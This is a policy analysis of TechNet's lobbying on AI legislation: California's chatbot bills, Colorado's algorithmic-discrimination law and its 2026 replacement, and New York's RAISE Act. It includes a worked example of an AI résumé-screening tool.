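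SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take breaks and must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Padilla's SB 300 would have made the rule on sexual content stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that operators would have had to prevent such content, rather than only take reasonable measures against it. The bill also covered "facilitating the exchange" of explicit material.

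Boykin signed TechNet's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) on January 9, with the Chamber and CCIA as co-signers. He asked the committee to let SB 243 take effect before changing it, but acknowledged that it had taken effect eight days earlier, so his request amounted to asking legislators to wait until they could see how the law worked. He also argued that a duty to "prevent" content, combined with the right to sue, would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault. An AI system's output is probabilistic, so even a well-designed filter will sometimes fail, and a company with extensive safeguards could face the same lawsuit as a company with none.

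The liability argument is serious, and SB 300's supporters confirmed its premise when they said that operators should "actually prevent" the content. The argument for waiting is weaker. Boykin wrote that there were "no clear gaps" for the bill to fill, but SB 243's rule on explicit material covers only "visual material", although companion chatbots communicate largely in words. SB 300 dropped that limit. However, the committee's main examples of harmful chatbots dated from before SB 243 took effect, so they could not show that the new law was failing.

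SB 300 does not appear to have become law. The California Family Council's *SB 300* lists a referral to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection as the bill's latest action. By then Padilla had a much broader bill, SB 1119, which required operators to assess risks to children, offer parental controls, limit children's time with a chatbot by default and undergo annual independent audits.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed SB 1119 unless amended, but TechNet is not among the five signatories of the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). TechNet wrote separately and raised the bill's overlap with SB 243, among other concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The bills do overlap on suicide protocols, reminders and telling children that they are talking to a machine, but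 SB 1119's parental controls, time limits and audits were new.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law amended section 22602 of the state's business code, which SB 300 would also have changed (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The final version kept the outside audits, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), although TechNet had called audit mandates premature. California expanded its chatbot rules less than nine months after SB 243 took effect, and before operators had to file their first annual reports under that law, due from July 2027.

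## Presentations, draft amendments and memoranda in Colorado and New York

In Colorado, TechNet was trying to change a law that had already passed. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, despite major misgivings, and companies had until February 1, 2026, to prepare. The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, not with the catastrophic risks that concerned Scott Wiener in California.

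### What SB 24-205 required

The law covered high-risk AI systems, which made a "consequential decision" about a person or were a substantial factor in making one. A system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a system could be high-risk even when a human made the final choice.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to Chambers and Partners' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*. Developers had to give deployers enough documentation to assess a system, and had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that it had caused, or probably caused, discrimination. Deployers needed a risk management program and had to assess each system at least once a year. When a decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain the main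 reasons, let the person correct inaccurate data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

In June 2024, a few weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Robert Rodriguez, the law's Senate sponsor, promised in a joint letter (2024) to work with industry and others on changes. The letter listed five areas for improvement, and a task force of 26 people, including lobbyists and four lawmakers, spent the rest of the year working on them.

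### TechNet's October presentation

TechNet addressed the task force on October 21, 2024. Five of its 16 slides promoted members' uses of AI, as the AI for America campaign did. In the last six, TechNet answered the officials' letter point by point.

The officials had suggested limiting the law to the most high-risk systems. TechNet agreed that the definitions needed work and said it would keep asking for amendments to "consequential decision" and "substantial factor". It was more guarded about the officials' idea of focusing on developers instead of small companies that use other firms' software. It said it had questions about whom the law covered, "though not in this exact approach". Many of TechNet's members are developers, so this change could have given them a larger share of the duties.

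TechNet was open to replacing advance disclosures with investigations by the attorney general after a problem arose. It supported the officials' general aim of making Colorado welcoming to new companies, and cited that aim in asking for the return of the right to cure, which legislators had removed from an earlier version of the bill. It also wanted to close what it called a "backdoor" to lawsuits by private individuals.

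TechNet most sharply criticized the consumer's right of appeal, calling it "untenable in its current form". The officials had proposed that people take their complaints to the attorney general instead of the company. TechNet welcomed a clarification but noted that it had previously asked legislators to remove the right. The slide gives no reason, but other critics warned that appeals could take up most of an organization's staff.

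TechNet also called a delay "prudent" because it would let Colorado align its law with those of other states. The three officials had already said they were open to this. TechNet added that Colorado's new definitions should be as good as possible because other states might look to them.

### The joint draft amendments

Two months later, TechNet proposed specific wording with the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Their *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024) is a 17-page draft, dated December 20, with a column of notes explaining each change. Mark Champoux presented it to the task force that day for the three groups. His slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), list the main requests and mark a few as still under review, including the definition of "substantial factor" and exceptions for small businesses.

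**Known risks.** The associations wanted developers to answer only for risks they knew about in a system's "intended and contracted uses". They argued that the law expected developers to predict what customers would do with their products. That complaint is fair for unexpected uses, but limiting the duty to intended uses would have dealt with it. The draft also excluded foreseeable risks within those uses, which developers are usually best placed to look for.

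The associations also wanted compliance with the law's specific requirements to be conclusive proof that a company had used reasonable care. Under the enacted version, compliance created only a presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to rebut.

The draft defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination law. The associations thought the enacted phrase, "unlawful differential treatment or impact", could be vague. The change may have been smaller than it looks, because the enacted phrase already included "unlawful". It would have mattered most where it was unclear whether existing law prohibits unequal effects as well as unequal treatment.

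**Disclosure to the attorney general.** Companies would have kept their records and handed them over only when the attorney general had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. They would no longer have had to report their own discrimination, a requirement the associations said "may be legally problematic". The notes do not explain why, though a company could reasonably fear that its report would become evidence in a lawsuit.

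These changes would have made it harder for the attorney general to find reasonable cause. The associations suggested instead that consumers report their concerns, which the attorney general could use to identify trends. But a person turned down for a loan sees only one decision, and discrimination by an algorithm often shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

A **right to cure** would have given a company 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue. The associations said this would encourage compliance instead of punishing honest mistakes under a new and technical law.

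The draft also contained a one-year delay, stronger protection for confidential information and limits on the attorney general's power to write rules. The associations also proposed to exempt every creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This was one of the largest changes in the draft, because lending was one of the main areas the law was meant to cover. In the note, the associations wrote only that the exemption "provides clarity" about which entities the law does not cover, though they argued elsewhere in the draft that federal regulators already oversee financial models.

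### An illustration: screening résumés

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees buys an AI tool that scores résumés, and its recruiter interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The tool lowers scores for gaps in employment, which puts women who took time off to raise children at a disadvantage. It also misreads the dates on one man's résumé and records a gap he never had.

Under SB 24-205 as enacted, the tool is high-risk because its scores largely determine who gets an interview. The developer has to guard against the bias if it was reasonably foreseeable, even if nobody had tested for it. The employer has to assess the tool every year and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. The man learns why the company rejected him, corrects the dates and can ask for a person to review his application.

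Under the December proposals, the developer would be responsible only if it knew about the bias, so a developer that had never tested for bias could be in a better legal position than one that had. The employer would still assess the tool each year but would not have to report what it found. The man would learn that AI was a substantial factor in the decision and that he could report his concerns to the attorney general. If enough applicants did so, the attorney general might notice a pattern and investigate, but an investigation would not get the man an interview.

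The law might not even cover the tool, because the draft appears to exempt systems that perform "a preparatory task" for an assessment. The employer could argue that scoring résumés only prepares for the recruiter's interviews.

Under either version, the women could still sue under ordinary anti-discrimination law, but the proposals would make it harder for them to learn that they had a case.

### The case for the 2024 duties

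Supporters of the law wanted companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. During the August 2025 special session, EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, urged legislators to keep the law's "important protections", including impact assessments and rights for individuals. Labor groups made a similar case in 2026, when legislators were about to drop the assessments. Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO said workers would have less protection without them, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

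At the same hearing, Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, predicted that the attorney general would not have the resources to handle all the violations, and recommended letting individuals sue. The budget supports his concern, because the 2026 law gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for its first fiscal year, on the assumption that it needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

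In May 2025 Weiser told senators that the 2024 law was "problematic" and that they should delay it by a year if they could not fix it in time (Weiser, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, therefore shared some of TechNet's doubts about it, although he did not endorse the associations' draft.

### Two failed attempts and a delay

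TechNet kept working with its two partners in 2025, holding a briefing for the industry on April 1. The invitation warned that the law "could stifle innovation and increase compliance burdens" (Colorado Technology Association, *AI Tech Affairs Briefing*, 2025). Rodriguez introduced a bill to revise the law, SB 25-318, on April 28, with about ten days left in the session. Technology companies and venture capitalists criticized it immediately, and it died on the last day, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025).

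Polis put the issue on the agenda of a special session that August. One bill, HB25B-1008, would have relied mainly on the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws. The associations had wanted a similar approach to the definition of discrimination. The Colorado Chamber's technology group still asked for amendments because of how the bill divided responsibility between developers and deployers (Colorado Chamber of Commerce, *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session*, 2025).

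Rodriguez announced a deal on his bill one Sunday night, but technology groups would not accept it (Kiowa County Press, 2025). Legislators instead moved the law's effective date to June 30, 2026.

In an opinion column, *The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025), The Gazette's Vince Bzdek cited an Axios count of 150 lobbyists working on AI for the technology industry, compared with 100 legislators. TechNet had hired several of the lobbyists. Bzdek called the industry the session's biggest winner, whereas Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* called the outcome "no victory for Big Tech" because the law was still standing. TechNet got some of the delay it had wanted in 2024, but none of the changes to companies' duties.

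### A new working group and a new law

In October 2025 Polis appointed another working group, this time without lawmakers or lobbyists. It had 19 voting members and a professional facilitator, and it met in private. TechNet's lobbyists were therefore excluded, but Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber, was a member.

Federal pressure grew while the group was meeting. The December 2025 executive order criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and Elon Musk's xAI challenged SB 24-205 in federal court. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) says the case led to a stay of enforcement because a replacement law seemed likely, not because a judge had found the law unconstitutional.

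In March 2026 the working group unanimously agreed on a framework. It dropped the duty to assess systems for discrimination and focused on telling people when and how a company had used AI. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported that the framework included a 90-day right to cure, the same period that TechNet and its partners had proposed. Rodriguez turned the framework into SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law.

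The bill required deployers to tell people, on request, about the types and sources of personal data behind an adverse decision. Andrew Wood, by then TechNet's director for the region, warned that this could expose proprietary information and asked that deployers disclose only the categories of data, The Sum & Substance reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) does not list Wood among those who testified on May 5, so he may have made the request in writing.

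The three associations that had worked together in 2024 did not all take the same position at this stage. According to the same record, the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill and the Colorado Chamber asked for amendments, although Furman praised the bill's balance. Nobody testified against it, and the committee approved it 5 to 0. CBS News (2026) reported that Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive".

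### How the new law compares with the 2024 requests

The table compares the associations' December 2024 draft with the text that legislators sent to Polis, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Request in December 2024 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| Hold developers responsible only for known risks | Developers must disclose known risks and limitations; the general duty of reasonable care is gone |
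| Define discrimination by existing law | No separate definition; companies can be liable under existing anti-discrimination law |
| Limit impact assessments to one a year | No impact assessments |
| Replace appeals with reports to the attorney general | Human review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Give records to the attorney general only on reasonable cause, with no self-reporting | No self-reporting; companies must keep records for three years |
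| 90 days to cure a violation | 60 days, until 2030, with exceptions for knowing or repeated violations |
| No private lawsuits based on the law | No new right to sue; existing rights remain |
| Exempt creditors under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors covered, but a federal notice can also serve as the state notice if it meets both sets of requirements |
| Protect all confidential or proprietary information | Protects trade secrets and information that other laws already protect |
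| Take effect in February 2027 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The new law places lighter duties on companies than the associations' own draft did. They had asked legislators to trim the impact assessments and risk management programs, and the legislature abolished both. TechNet got much less of what it wanted on individual rights. Applicants and borrowers can still correct their data and ask for human review, although the phrase "commercially reasonable" gives companies some room to refuse. Wood's request also failed, since the final text still covers the "types, categories, and sources" of data, but the law lets companies withhold trade secrets, which partly addresses his concern.

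In the résumé example, the man whose dates were wrong would be nearly as well off as under the 2024 law. He could learn what role the tool played, correct the error and ask for a review. The women would lose more, because the employer would no longer have to check whether the tool was biased. They or the attorney general would have to discover the pattern.

The similarities do not show that TechNet caused the changes. In June 2024, before TechNet presented its slides, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had suggested narrower definitions and enforcement after the fact. The working group included labor and consumer advocates who agreed to the framework, and its members negotiated under threat from a federal lawsuit. The law also includes a rule, absent from the associations' draft, that generally bars developers and deployers from using a contract to make the other party pay for their own discrimination.

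The dispute then moved to the attorney general's rules. Weiser's office published draft rules in August 2026 and had to adopt final ones by January 1, 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). In October, the US Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the Colorado Chamber, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Weiser's office offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. As of November 20, the January date had not changed (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

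### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act concerns frontier models. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it based on California's SB 53, and legislators amended it in 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's usual one. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

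Neither TechNet nor Christopher Gilrein, its director for New York, appears to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act. Several other trade associations sent a letter about the bill in May 2025, but TechNet did not sign it, so the letter's arguments are not evidence of TechNet's view. TechNet's March 2025 request for a federal moratorium on state frontier laws, which would have covered the RAISE Act, is better evidence. It shows that TechNet did not want states to pass such laws, but it does not show whether Gilrein lobbied against the bill in Albany or sought any of the amendments.
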